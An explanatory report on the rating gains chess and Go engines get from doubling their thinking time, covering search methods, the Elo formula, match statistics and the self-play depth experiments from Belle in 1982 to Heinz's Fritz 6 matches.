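# How much rating chess and Go engines gain when their thinking time is doubled

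## What it means to gain rating from a doubling of thinking time

Chess and Go engines choose a move by searching through possible continuations and evaluating the positions at the end of them. With more time, or on a faster computer, an engine searches more positions and usually plays better. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) dates the first published attempts to relate the strength of chess programs to computing power to 1978, when Gillogly and Newborn independently published theirs. The gain is usually measured in Elo per doubling, which is the number of rating points an engine gains from twice the time, twice the speed or twice the number of positions to search. Most of the dispute since 1978 has been about whether that number stays constant as engines get stronger and, if not, why.

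### How time becomes depth

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. An engine that tried every line to a depth of two plies (a ply is one move by one side) would reach about 1,200 final positions, rising to 1.5 million at four plies and 1.8 billion at six. An evaluation function scores each final position, mostly on material and the mobility of the pieces. The engine then works backwards from those scores to the current position, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for it.

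Most chess engines use alpha-beta search, which reaches the same answer as a full search while examining far fewer nodes (a node is one position examined during the search). Suppose the engine has found that move A is worth 3 against the best defence, and the first reply it tries against move B holds B to 2. B is then worth at most 2, so the engine skips the opponent's other replies to it. In the best case, this cuts the number of final positions to roughly its square root (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020), for instance from 1,000,000 to 1,000, so the same effort reaches twice the depth. In chess, each further ply then multiplies the work by about 5.9, the square root of 35, instead of by 35.

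The best case depends on trying the strongest move first. Engines come close to it through iterative deepening: they search to depth 1, then depth 2, then depth 3, and so on until time runs out, using the results of each pass to order the moves for the next. The early passes take little time compared with the last one. Given more time, an engine can complete more passes and so search deeper. Modern engines also cut short lines that look poor on a shallow check, which further reduces the time each ply takes but risks discarding a good move.

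None of this worked well in Go. A Go position has 200 or more possible moves, and programmers never found a quick formula for judging who is ahead. The breakthrough came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one sample at a time. For each sample, the program moves down the tree from the current position, adds a new position at the edge, plays the game out from there with random or nearly random moves, and records the result at every position on the path. Later engines such as AlphaZero replace the random game with a neural network's estimate of the result.

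The rule for walking down decides where the effort goes. In the common version that Plaat describes, the program picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + C·√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of samples the move has had, w the number of those it won, N the number of samples at the parent position and C a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves with few samples. Take two moves after one sample each, with C = 1. The move that won has a value of 1.83 and the move that lost has 0.83, so the next sample goes to the winner. But even if that move wins every time, the neglected move's second term keeps growing, and the eleventh sample goes back to it. Doubling the time doubles the number of samples, which makes the win rates more reliable and extends the tree along the promising lines. Such a search has no single depth, so experiments with Go engines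 measure time or samples, not plies.

### The rating scale

The Elo system links the difference D between two ratings to the score E that the higher-rated player should expect per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes, contains the worked case of 200 points, for which E is 0.7597, or about 76%. An experimenter needs the formula the other way round, because a match yields a score and the rating difference is the unknown:

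D = 400·log₁₀(E/(1 − E))

If the engine with twice the time scores 64%, then E/(1 − E) is 0.64/0.36, or 1.78. The logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and D comes to 100 points. (In the official conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, 64% corresponds to 102 points. The table goes back to Elo's original version of the system, which used a normal curve where the formula above uses a logistic one. Differences of this size are too small to matter here.)

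The formula uses only rating differences, so an experiment can report the gain from a doubling without fixing the engine's absolute strength. It also assumes that differences add up. If B is rated 100 points above A, and C 100 points above B, then C should score 76% against A. Curves that span ten or more doublings usually add up the differences from matches between neighbouring thinking times, because a direct match between the two ends would be too one-sided to measure the difference. At a score near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo. At 90% it corresponds to about 20, and at 100% the difference is indeterminate, though FIDE's table lists a notional 800.

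The formula also uses only the total score, not the mix of wins, draws and losses. In 100 games, 64 wins and 36 losses give a score of 64%, and so do 28 wins and 72 draws. When nearly all games are drawn, the score stays close to 50% even if one engine is stronger, and this by itself shrinks Elo differences (draw compression).

### Three claims under one name

People say that thinking time has "diminishing returns" and mean quite different things by it.

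Each extra second of thinking time gains an engine less rating than the last, even if every doubling gains the same amount. Suppose an engine gains exactly 100 points from every doubling, so that its rating is a constant plus 100·log₂(t), where t is the time per move. Such a curve is log-linear. Going from one second to two gains 100 points, and so does going from one minute to two, but the sixty-first second by itself gains only 2.4 points. This decline in gain per second comes entirely from the logarithm, so it is not evidence of anything about chess.

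A stronger claim is that each doubling gains less than the last, for example 100 points, then 80, then 65. Most of the experiments were designed to detect this flattening. Heinz and other chess researchers call it "diminishing returns", though they often count in plies rather than doublings. From here on, this report uses the phrase to mean that each doubling gains less than the last.

The strongest claim is that more thinking time can't gain any more rating. A finite game with no hidden information has a best possible result, and a program that already achieves it can't do better. In checkers, for example, researchers have proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so two perfect programs would draw every game, however long they had to think.

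Shrinking gains from each doubling are only weak evidence that an engine's rating is near a ceiling. Suppose one engine gains 100, 50, 33 and 25 points from its first four doublings, where each gain is 100 divided by the number of the doubling. If this pattern continues, its total gain will grow slowly but without limit. Suppose another engine gains 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 points, half as much each time. If that pattern continues, its total gain will never exceed 200 points. After four doublings, the totals are 208 and 188, a difference of only about 20 points.

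An engine can also stop improving long before it reaches perfect play because of a flaw in the program. If its pruning rules discard the winning move at every depth, no amount of extra time will let it find that move. A flat curve may therefore reflect a limit of the game or only of the program, and we can't tell which from one program's curve.

### From plies to doublings

Many of the older results are in Elo per ply. To compare them with Elo per doubling one has to know what a ply costs. If each ply multiplies the nodes by a branching factor b, a ply costs log₂(b) doublings, and so

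Elo per doubling = Elo per ply / log₂(b)

Ken Thompson's chess machine Belle gained an average of 246 rating points per ply in matches against itself in 1982. A branching factor of 5.5 is reasonable for a full-width program of that era (the alpha-beta ideal was 5.9). At that factor, each extra ply takes log₂(5.5) ≈ 2.46 doublings of thinking time, so Belle gained about 100 points per doubling.

Old figures for converting search depth into doublings of thinking time do not carry over to new engines. In a search from the starting position, the open-source chess engine Stockfish 17 used 631,058 nodes to reach depth 20 and 6,276,969 to reach depth 30. That is a factor of 9.9 for ten plies, or about 1.26 per ply. Each extra ply therefore took about a third of a doubling (log₂ 1.26), or three plies per doubling, compared with two and a half doublings per ply for Belle.

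The b in the formula has to be the growth from one depth to the next. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Branching Factor* defines the effective branching factor in this way: the average ratio of the nodes, or the time, in one pass of iterative deepening to those in the pass before. The thirtieth root of Stockfish's node count at depth 30 is not equivalent. It gives 1.68, which would make a ply equal to three quarters of a doubling, because it averages in the early plies, where the count grows faster. A single step is also unreliable, since Stockfish's count nearly doubled from depth 23 to depth 24 but rose by only 11% from depth 26 to depth 27. The growth should therefore be averaged over several plies, and preferably over many positions.

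An engine's gain per ply can fall while its gain per doubling rises. Stockfish 17's search grew by a factor of about 1.67 per ply between depths 10 and 20, and about 1.26 between depths 20 and 30. If an engine with those growth rates gained 60 points per ply in the lower range and 30 in the upper, its gain per ply would halve, but its gain per doubling would rise from about 81 points to about 90. A decline per ply is therefore evidence that gains per doubling are flattening only if the growth per ply stays roughly steady.

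The meaning of a ply also varies between programs. Heinz distinguishes a true fixed depth, in which every line has the same length, from a fixed iteration depth, in which the number limits only the outer loop and the program still extends some lines and cuts others. In most engines, a "depth 12" setting is a fixed iteration depth. When the forum user jack512 asked in *Computer Chess Strength* whether Thompson's old figures still held, someone replied that an extra ply was worth about 50 Elo and often took less than double the time, because selective search makes each ply faster but less accurate. This was an experienced guess without match data, but its direction agrees with Stockfish's node counts.

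### How many games a measurement needs

A match is a sample, and small samples of games are very noisy. If the score is w over n games, its standard error is

√(w(1 − w)/n)

and the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score in about 95% of cases. For an engine that scores 64%, a measured gain of 100 points, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Games | Standard error of the score (percentage points) | 95% range of the score | The same range in Elo |
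|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7 | 43% to 85% | −49 to +302 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 55% to 73% | +32 to +176 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 61% to 67% | +78 to +123 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 63% to 65% | +93 to +107 |

A score of 13 points out of 20, the closest a 20-game match can come to 64%, is not enough to show that the engine with more time is stronger. A score of 64% over 100 games is enough, but the size of the gain remains very uncertain.

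Flattening is harder to detect than a gain because it is a difference between two gains, each with its own error. Suppose that one doubling truly adds 100 rating points and the next adds 80. The expected scores are 64.0% and 61.3%, a gap of 2.7 percentage points. With 1,000 games in each match, the 95% margin on the difference between the scores is about 4.2 percentage points, well above that gap. Each match would need about 2,500 games to reduce the margin to the size of the gap.

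The formula overestimates the standard error when there are draws. It treats every draw as half a win and half a loss, as Heinz notes of his own use of it, but real draws make scores less variable than that. If a 64% score consists of 38% wins, 52% draws and 10% losses, the actual standard error is about a third smaller than the formula's, and about 1,100 games per match would be enough for the same comparison. Heinz analyzed hypothetical results and concluded that assessing diminishing returns requires at least 1,000 games per match. Most of the self-play matches he reviewed had between 16 and 80 games.

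### Three designs

The oldest kind of controlled experiment is a self-play match between two copies of one program, identical except that one searches a ply deeper. The computer's speed doesn't affect the result, so anyone with the same program can repeat the match, and Heinz could spread his games over machines from 300 to 500 MHz. However, the match measures the gain per ply, which is hard to convert into a gain per doubling of thinking time. Searching to a fixed depth is also an unnatural way to play, since it takes no account of how much work a position needs.

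In self-play at different thinking times, an engine plays a copy of itself that has twice the time or twice the processor speed, which measures Elo per doubling directly. This method is closer to how people use engines. The result depends on the starting time, so a figure means little without it; doubling from a tenth of a second and doubling from three minutes are separate measurements.

In both designs, a weakness is that the two copies of the engine have the same evaluation function, with the same gaps, so the copy that searches longer may win by a larger margin than it would against a different engine. Heinz regarded the size of self-play rating differences as unresolved, but still thought self-play was the best method available.

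Time odds between different programs avoid the problem of testing an engine against a copy of itself. The experimenter gives the weaker engine more and more time until the match is level, then reports how many times more time it needed than its opponent. A level match is level on any rating scale, so this multiple does not depend on how Elo treats draws. But it reflects both the value of time to the weaker engine and the quality gap between the programs, and it can change with the starting time control.

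## Belle and the depth matches of 1978 to 1997

James Gillogly's chess program Tech searched by brute force, judged final positions on material alone, and used a little positional analysis to choose between moves that came out equal. *The technology chess program* (1972) proposed this simple design as a benchmark that would play better as computers improved. Gillogly's 1978 doctoral thesis introduced the "technology curve", which the Chessprogramming wiki defines as a graph of playing strength against the binary logarithm of nodes per second. Each doubling of speed is one step along the horizontal axis, so if every doubling adds the same amount of strength, the graph is a straight line.

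In the same year, the computer scientist Monty Newborn compared existing programs' tournament results with the number of nodes each program searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. His work led to the rule that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 points to its rating.

Newborn's method compares programs that differed in more than speed. The rule overstates the gain from speed if the faster programs also had better evaluation functions, and understates it if some programs were slow because they spent their time on chess knowledge.

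### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson avoided this problem by having one machine, Belle, play itself. He and the physicist Joe Condon had built Belle at Bell Labs, with special hardware to generate moves and evaluate positions. It searched eight plies deep when it won its first computer championship in 1978 (Marsh, 2019, *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*).

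In Thompson's first experiment, published in 1982, copies of Belle searching 3 to 8 plies played five 20-game matches, each between copies one ply apart. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply, equivalent to a score of about 80%. Newborn reports two of the results in his book *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997). The 4-ply copy beat the 3-ply copy 16–4, and the 5-ply copy beat the 4-ply copy 14.5–5.5. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to gains of 241 and 168 points.

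For the second experiment, published in 1983, Condon and Thompson played every depth from 4 to 9 plies against every other, in 15 matches of 20 games each. The average gain was 217 points per ply. Each copy now played 100 games, but many were one-sided. At 217 points per ply, a copy should score about 92% against an opponent two plies shallower and 98% against one three plies shallower, and it is hard to estimate the gap precisely from such lopsided results.

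Condon and Thompson compared their results with Newborn's rule. Each extra ply took Belle two and a half doublings of thinking time, for which the rule predicts a gain of roughly 250 points. The first experiment averaged 246 points per ply, though with so few games the close agreement is partly luck.

### Did Belle's gains shrink with depth?

Heinz sees no diminishing returns at any depth in the first experiment and a slight hint of them in the second, from 6 plies on. Condon and Thompson themselves wrote in 1983 that Newborn's rule held from 4 to 6 plies, the range of the programs Newborn had studied, but that ratings "do not grow as fast as predicted" beyond that. They left any major conclusions to the reader.

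Newborn was more definite in 1997, when he contrasted his own curve, which was almost straight up to a rating of about 2500, with Thompson's results, in which the gains shrank above 2000. Thompson gave a different account in the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005). He remembered the curve as "asymptotic" but said that Belle had been on the steep part, so one couldn't tell where it would level off. He said that each doubling of computing power in that era added 100 rating points.

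The first three accounts all put the slowdown in the upper part of the second experiment. They disagree mainly about how seriously to take it. Newborn treats it as a finding, while Heinz treats it as a hint without statistical significance. Thompson's recollection is harder to reconcile with these because it puts the slowdown somewhere beyond the depths he measured, but he was speaking more than twenty years later.

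The small number of games supports Heinz. For the 16–4 result, the standard error of an 80% score over 20 games is 8.9 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 62% to 98%, or from 89 to roughly 640 rating points. Even this range is too narrow, since Heinz warns that the formula understates the spread when one side scores four points or fewer. For the 14.5–5.5 result, the range is 20 to 426 rating points. The apparent drop from 241 to 168 rating points between the two matches comes from a difference of one and a half game points.

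Matches of this length could have missed a large decline. If the gain fell from 250 rating points for one ply to 150 for a later one, the deeper copy would be expected to score 16.2 out of 20 in the first match and 14.1 in the second, a difference of about two points. The 95% margin of error on that difference is more than five points. Many draws would reduce the margin, but cutting it by a third would still leave it at three and a half points. Each match would need about 130 games to bring the margin down to the size of the expected difference.

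Analyzing all five matches of the first experiment together makes a decline somewhat easier to detect. But a straight line fitted through the five scores would reveal one only if the score fell by more than 20 percentage points from the first match to the last, from 80% to below 60%, or from 241 rating points per ply to below 70. A decline half as large could easily have gone unnoticed, and chance alone could have produced a modest one.

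People who had not done this arithmetic could underestimate how many games a match needs. In *Suggested chess experiment* (1999), an online discussion, Henri Arsenault independently proposed an experiment much like Thompson's and guessed that 9 games per match would give 90% confidence and 16 games 95%. Heinz replied, based on his own work, that it takes about 500 games to assess a rating difference of 70 points and 1,000 to assess a difference of 40 to 50.

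### The experiments that followed

Over the next fourteen years, other programmers repeated the experiment with their own programs. The table gives the figures Heinz collected, with Belle included for comparison.

| Program | Published | What differed between the copies | Games | Games per match | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | One ply, from 3 to 8 | 100 | 20 | 246 per ply |
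| Belle | 1983 | All pairs from 4 to 9 plies | 300 | 20 | 217 per ply |
| TechMate | 1988 | Thinking time | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling |
| Hitech | 1990 | All pairs from 4 to 9 plies | 1,056 with Lotech | 16 | 195 per ply |
| Lotech | 1990 | All pairs from 4 to 9 plies | 1,056 with Hitech | 16 | 232 per ply |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | Search speed, nine doublings | 450 | 50 | 109 per doubling |
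| Phoenix | 1996 | One ply, from 3 to 9 | 120 | 20 | 228 per ply |
| The Turk | 1997 | One ply, from 3 to 9 | 480 | 80 | About 200 per ply |

If all these programs needed as many doublings as Belle to search one ply deeper, the per-ply results would correspond to between 79 and 100 points per doubling. That range is near Newborn's rule, as is the 109 points measured directly for Zugzwang. The conversion is rough because the later programs may well have had different branching factors. A program that needed only two doublings per ply would have gained more per doubling than estimated here.

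TechMate's results differed from those of the other programs. Alex and Barbara Szabo connected two Atari ST home computers and had copies of TechMate play each other at different time settings. Szabo and Szabo (1988) combined the results with Belle's in a single technology curve and concluded that the advantage of better technology "rapidly decreases" as machines and algorithms become more powerful. Heinz found only slight diminishing returns at the longer thinking times in the TechMate games, and judged that the Szabos had played too few games at those settings to be sure.

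The number of games per match varied widely. At the average gain of 156 points, a match of 1,367 games narrows the gain to between about 137 and 177 points, while a match of 32 games leaves it anywhere between 38 and 327. The total of 6,882 games is therefore little evidence about the part of the curve where flattening would show. The joint curve is a weak basis for the word "rapidly" because it had to put Belle's plies and TechMate's seconds on one scale, and the programs differed in other ways too.

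Hans Berliner's team tested search and chess knowledge together. They made six versions of their machine Hitech, searching 4 to 9 plies, and six of Lotech, the same machine with a reduced evaluation function. Lotech still took account of material, pawn structure and how central the pieces were, but not of king safety or other specific knowledge. Every version played 16 games against every other. Robert Hyatt, the author of the chess program Crafty, typed out the full results in the discussion that Arsenault had started, and the one-ply matches among them came out like this:

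| Depths | Hitech: points for the deeper copy, out of 16 | Lotech: points for the deeper copy, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 4 | 13.5 | 13 |
| 6 against 5 | 12 | 13 |
| 7 against 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 8 against 7 | 13 | 14 |
| 9 against 8 | 13 | 14 |

Neither column falls steadily. Heinz saw possible signs of diminishing returns in the overall ratings from 6 plies onwards, but no clear trend. The margin of error on a score of 13 out of 16 is about three points either way, so even the largest difference in the table could be due to chance.

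The matches between Hitech and Lotech raise a different doubt. At 5 plies, Lotech drew 8–8 with Hitech at 4. At 9 plies, it was about level with Hitech at 7, winning 8.5–7.5. Lotech therefore needed four extra plies to keep pace with Hitech's three, which suggests that a ply was worth less to Lotech. Yet on average Lotech gained more rating points per ply, 232 against Hitech's 195. With 16 games per match, this discrepancy may be due to chance. But it is one reason to ask how large self-play rating differences really are, an unresolved question that Heinz mentions, citing the Hitech article.

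Zugzwang was a parallel program, and Mysliwietz, who ran the experiment, varied its speed by giving each copy a different number of processors. In each of his nine matches, one copy was about twice as fast as the other. The figures in Junghanns (1997) label these matches by time, from 8 seconds against 4 up to 2,048 against 1,024. The longest time is 512 times the shortest, which is nine doublings. At Belle's branching factor, nine doublings add fewer than four plies. The depth experiments covered a wider range of five or six plies, equivalent to between 12 and 15 doublings.

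The average gain of 109 points corresponds to a score of 65%. A single 50-game match with that score gives a range of 14 to 224 points for the true gain. Heinz put the 95% range for the true average at 76 to 143 points, which matches the formula's result for all 450 games together. He saw no decline in the gain across the nine doublings, but concluded that the experiment neither supports nor refutes diminishing returns. Mysliwietz was himself an early critic of such experiments, complaining in 1994 about their statistical uncertainty.

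Of the last two programs, Jonathan Schaeffer's Phoenix showed a possible decline only in its final match, which consisted of 20 games at 9 plies against 8. The Turk's scores, by contrast, rose steadily from 6 plies onwards, although Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued from other measurements that errors by the programs and the length of self-play games hid a real decline.

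### From match results to forecasts

If the curve stays straight and computers keep doubling in speed at a steady pace, a program's rating rises by the same amount every year, and extending that trend gives the year in which the program passes the world champion. David Levy and Newborn plotted chess programs' best tournament results by year. Levy had asked in the title of a 1986 article when brute-force programs would beat Kasparov, and by 1997 he was calling this kind of forecasting the "meta-science of prediction in computer chess".

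Small differences in the assumed curve lead to very different predictions. A program rated 2300 that gains 100 points from every doubling needs five doublings, or 32 times the speed, to reach 2800. If each doubling instead gains a fifth less than the one before (100, 80, 64 and so on), the program reaches about 2636 after five doublings and never reaches 2800. The experiments with 16 or 20 games per match had too few games to distinguish these two curves over the first few doublings.

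Thompson made his own forecast in the early 1980s. Using what he later called in an interview "really fake-y back of the envelope calculations", he predicted that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would compete for the world title, though it might not win. In the same interview he put Belle at about 2300 with an 8-ply search. At 250 points per ply, a machine would reach 2800 at 10 plies and 3300 at 12, far above any human player. Anatoly Karpov, the world champion at the time, was rated about 2700. A machine starting from Belle's level would need to gain only 80 to 100 points per ply to reach that rating at 12 or 13 plies.

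So Thompson assumed much smaller gains in his forecast than a straight-line continuation of his own match results would give. He may have expected the curve to flatten, or he may have doubted that self-play ratings would carry over to games against people; the interview is consistent with both. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't show which explanation is right, because Deep Blue differed from Belle in much more than search depth.

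Playing Belle at greater depths was the obvious check, but according to Newborn, the computing time deterred Thompson. In 1985 Newborn tried a method that took less computing. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies and recorded when a deeper search changed its choice of move, assuming that the new choice was usually better. According to Heinz, the results correlated closely with those of Thompson's matches. However, counting changed moves does not measure how many rating points the changes add.

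## Crafty and Fritz 6, and the first firm evidence of a decline

Newborn hypothesized from his 1985 results with Belle that the more often an extra ply changes the move a program chooses, the more playing strength that ply adds. If he was right, an experimenter can look for diminishing returns without playing any games. A program that uses iterative deepening picks a best move after every pass, so one deep search of a position gives its choice at every depth up to the last, whereas a self-play game takes more than a hundred searches to give a single result.

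### Counting changed moves

Hyatt and Newborn applied the method to a modern program in 1997. They had Crafty search 347 positions, taken from real games at every seventh move, to a depth of 14 plies. The rate of changes fell at first, but from 9 to 14 plies it stayed at about 15% to 17%. If Newborn's hypothesis is right, each ply in that range added about as much strength as the one before.

Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought. As he explains in *Experimental Results* (1999), he removed duplicate positions, which left 343, and also recorded whether each new choice was "fresh", meaning that the program had not preferred that move at any shallower depth. He ran the same analysis on Crafty's published results. His counts appear separately for each phase of the game, in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, *Experimental Results for the Middlegame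 Positions* and *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*. Added together, as percentages of all 343 positions, they come to this:

| Depth in plies | Crafty: changed | Crafty: fresh | DarkThought: changed | DarkThought: fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 26% | 40% | 34% |
| 5 | 30% | 18% | 29% | 17% |
| 7 | 24% | 12% | 21% | 11% |
| 9 | 18% | 6% | 22% | 9% |
| 10 | 17% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
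| 11 | 17% | 9% | 17% | 6% |
| 12 | 17% | 7% | 15% | 7% |
| 13 | 15% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| 14 | 15% | 6% | 14% | 5% |

Heinz saw no conclusive trend towards fewer changes at great depth. The only hint of one was a drop in DarkThought's rate to 13.7% at the last ply, but the rate was still roughly 15% when he later extended its searches to 16 plies.

However, 343 positions are too few to show that a rate is constant. At a rate of 16%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Crafty's figures from 9 plies onwards fit both a constant rate and a slow fall from 19% to 13%.

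Steenhuisen (2005) used more positions and searched deeper, running Crafty to 20 plies on some positions and to 18 on a set of 4,500 opening positions. With 4,500 positions, the margin of error on a rate of 16% is about one percentage point. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and faster in positions nearer the end of the game. An exponential fall removes the same fraction of the remaining rate at each ply, which can look like a plateau over a few plies. If that fraction were a tenth, for example, a rate of 20% at 9 plies would drop to about 12% at 14. Both figures are within the margin of error of Crafty's results in the table, so the 1997 plateau may have been partly noise.

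Ed Schröder kept a similar count in his program Rebel and got a much lower rate. He reported in *The law of diminishing returns* (Schröder, 2002) that the chance of a new best move was below 2% from 16 plies on, whereas DarkThought still changed its best move in roughly 15% of positions at that depth. The choice of positions may explain part of the gap. Hyatt, Newborn and Heinz searched every position to the same depth. If Rebel's count came from searches with a time limit, the positions in which it reached 16 plies were probably simpler than average, with fewer moves to choose between.

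Guid and Bratko (2007) ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the decline in changes depended on the quality of the program's evaluation function, on how far one side was ahead and, to some extent, on the phase of the game and the material left on the board. Another program may therefore well produce a different curve of change rates, even on the same positions.

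### When a new move is no improvement

When a deeper search changes the move a program chooses, the new move is often about as good as the old one, though Newborn assumed it was usually better. When several moves have nearly the same score, small shifts in the evaluation can reorder them from one pass to the next. Many programs also alternate between two moves as depth increases, because odd-depth searches end on the program's own move and even-depth searches end on the opponent's.

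These reversals made up a large part of the changes that Hyatt, Newborn and Heinz counted. At 14 plies, DarkThought changed its choice in 47 positions. It went back to the move it had chosen two plies earlier in 12 of them, and the new move was fresh in only 16. Crafty made 53 changes at that depth, including 17 reversals of this kind and 21 fresh moves.

The rate of move changes can fall for reasons unrelated to strength, as it did in the endgame positions. Between 9 and 14 plies, DarkThought changed its move in 15% of the endgame and late middlegame positions and in 20% of the others. Crafty did so in 13% and 19%. Heinz traced the difference almost entirely to fewer odd-even reversals. The programs found fresh moves about as often as in the other positions, so the lower rate does not mean that extra depth was worth less in endgames.

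Heinz took the fresh moves as support for Newborn's hypothesis, since they made up 30% to 50% of all changes on average, regardless of depth. They are a better measure than the raw count of changes, but they still don't measure how much each new move gains. A program that avoids losing a rook at 4 plies and one that improves its position by a tenth of a pawn at 14 plies have each made one change. If changes at greater depths tend to gain less, the gain in strength can shrink even though the rate of changes stays the same.

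### Errors and long games

Junghanns and his colleagues tried to explain why matches between programs had shown a clear decline in returns in checkers and Othello but not in chess, where a copy searching one ply deeper regularly scored around 80% of the points. They argued that returns in chess were diminishing too, but that programs searching up to 9 plies made too many errors for match scores to show it. The length of self-play games added to the effect by giving both copies more chances to err.

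A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that the first serious mistake loses the game, that the shallower copy makes one on 8% of its moves and the deeper copy on 3.2%, and that games last 60 moves. One of the copies nearly always errs, and the deeper copy scores about 71%. Now suppose that searching another ply halves both error rates, to 4% and 1.6%. The deeper copy's extra ply has fewer mistakes left to prevent, but one of the copies still errs in 97% of games, and the shallower copy is still two and a half times as likely to err first. The deeper copy therefore scores about 71% again. Halving the error rates again lowers its score to 67%, and halving them once more lowers it to 62%, because more games contain no serious mistake and end in draws.

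If the games stop after 20 moves instead, and those without a mistake count as draws, the first halving already lowers the score from 69% to 65%. Junghanns and his colleagues looked for the hidden decline in data other than match scores. According to Heinz, they had the programs Phoenix and The Turk search about 1,000 positions from self-play games to 9 plies, recorded new best moves and other information, and claimed to have found evidence of diminishing returns.

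Heinz was not convinced that their claims would hold up under rigorous methodological and statistical testing. Even if the argument is right, the decline it describes would not show in an ordinary match, and the question since Thompson had been whether the rating gain in ordinary matches shrinks.

The flat curves may also have come from too few games, as with Belle. If The Turk's true score had fallen by 6 percentage points, from 72% at one depth to 66% two plies deeper, its 80-game matches might not have shown it. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two such matches would have been about 14 points.

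### The Fritz 6 matches

In Heinz's view, the earlier matches had too few games, and nobody else could repeat them because every experimenter had used a private program and several had used special hardware.

For his own experiment, Heinz chose Fritz 6, a commercial program for ordinary PCs. Its publisher, ChessBase, added a handicap self-play option at his request. Fritz drew its openings at random from a large book, and the two copies played each one twice with colours reversed. Heinz switched off learning, endgame databases, early resignation and thinking on the opponent's time. He gave both copies the same amount of memory for storing positions, so the deeper copy did not also have an advantage in memory.

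He first checked the openings with 2,500 games between identical copies searching 8 plies. White scored 51.4%, so the openings gave neither colour a large advantage. He then played seven matches, 14,650 games in all, in which one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. The table gives the deeper copy's wins and losses, and the last column is his 95% range converted from scores to Elo.

| Depths | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Gain in Elo | 95% range |
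|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 146 to 173 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 155 to 183 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 124 to 151 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 104 to 133 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 90 to 135 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 80 to 123 |
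| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 63 to 106 |

The rise from 159 to 169 points is within the margin of error. After that, the gain falls in every match, and by 12 plies it is half its peak.

Heinz tested whether the fall could be chance by checking whether any single value lay inside all seven ranges. If every ply added the same strength, one should, apart from the occasional unlucky match. None does, because the ranges for the first two matches begin at 146 and 155 points, and those for the last four all end at 135 or below. This was the first statistically firm evidence of diminishing returns per ply in chess self-play. The test is cautious, because his formula overstates the error when many games end in draws.

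As search depth increased, the deeper copy's wins fell from 56% to 36% of games and draws rose from 31% to 52%, while its losses stayed near 11% after the first match. The extra draws came mostly from both sides searching deeper rather than from the narrowing gap between them, since the identical 8-ply copies in the calibration match drew 43% of their games, between the 40% drawn at 8 against 7 plies and the 45% at 9 against 8.

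A high draw rate by itself shrinks Elo differences, so part of the decline may come from the rating scale. But the deeper copy's advantage also fell in decisive games. It won 85% of them at depth 7 against depth 6, about 80% in the matches from 9 against 8 through 11 against 10, and 75% at 12 against 11.

The average length of the games stayed between 63 and 68 moves, so Heinz had found a decline in the scores of full-length games. It began below 9 plies, the depth at which Junghanns and his colleagues thought errors still hid it. This doesn't refute their account, because Fritz was a strong program and may have made fewer mistakes at 8 plies than The Turk did. Their argument would then predict that Fritz's decline should show earlier.

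The results are harder to reconcile with Newborn's hypothesis. Between 9 and 12 plies, Fritz's gain fell by 29%, from 118 to 84 points, while Crafty's rate of changed moves went only from 18% to 17%. DarkThought's rate fell from 22% to 15%, about the same proportion as Fritz's gain. The comparison is loose because nobody had both counted changed moves and played matches of this size with the same program. Still, a steady change rate was evidently a poor sign that gains in strength were steady too.

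### The shape of the decline

Heinz could not say how fast the gains shrink. He thought his data still allowed for two plateaus, one from 5 to 8 plies and a lower one from 8 to 12, though he considered this highly unlikely.

His figures rule out the first plateau. The range for 7 against 6 begins at 155 points and the range for 8 against 7 ends at 151, so no single gain fits both. He was right that the ranges for the second plateau overlap, since all four include a gain of 105 points, but overlap is weak evidence that the gains are equal. The scores in the 9 against 8 and 12 against 11 matches differ by 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 3.5. That suggests a decline within the second plateau as well, although picking the two most distant matches makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

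It is harder to predict what happens beyond 12 plies. The gain fell from 169 points to 84 over five steps. If it keeps falling by 17 points per ply, it reaches zero after another five plies, and Fritz has only about 170 points left to gain. If each gain is 13% smaller than the one before, the gains never reach zero and add up to about 560 more points. The second curve fits the middle of the table a little better, but the ranges for the deepest matches are more than 40 points wide, and both curves pass through all of them. Heinz proposed playing more games at the same depths and then going deeper. He also wanted tests of other programs, to make sure he was not measuring "weird artifacts of Fritz 6".

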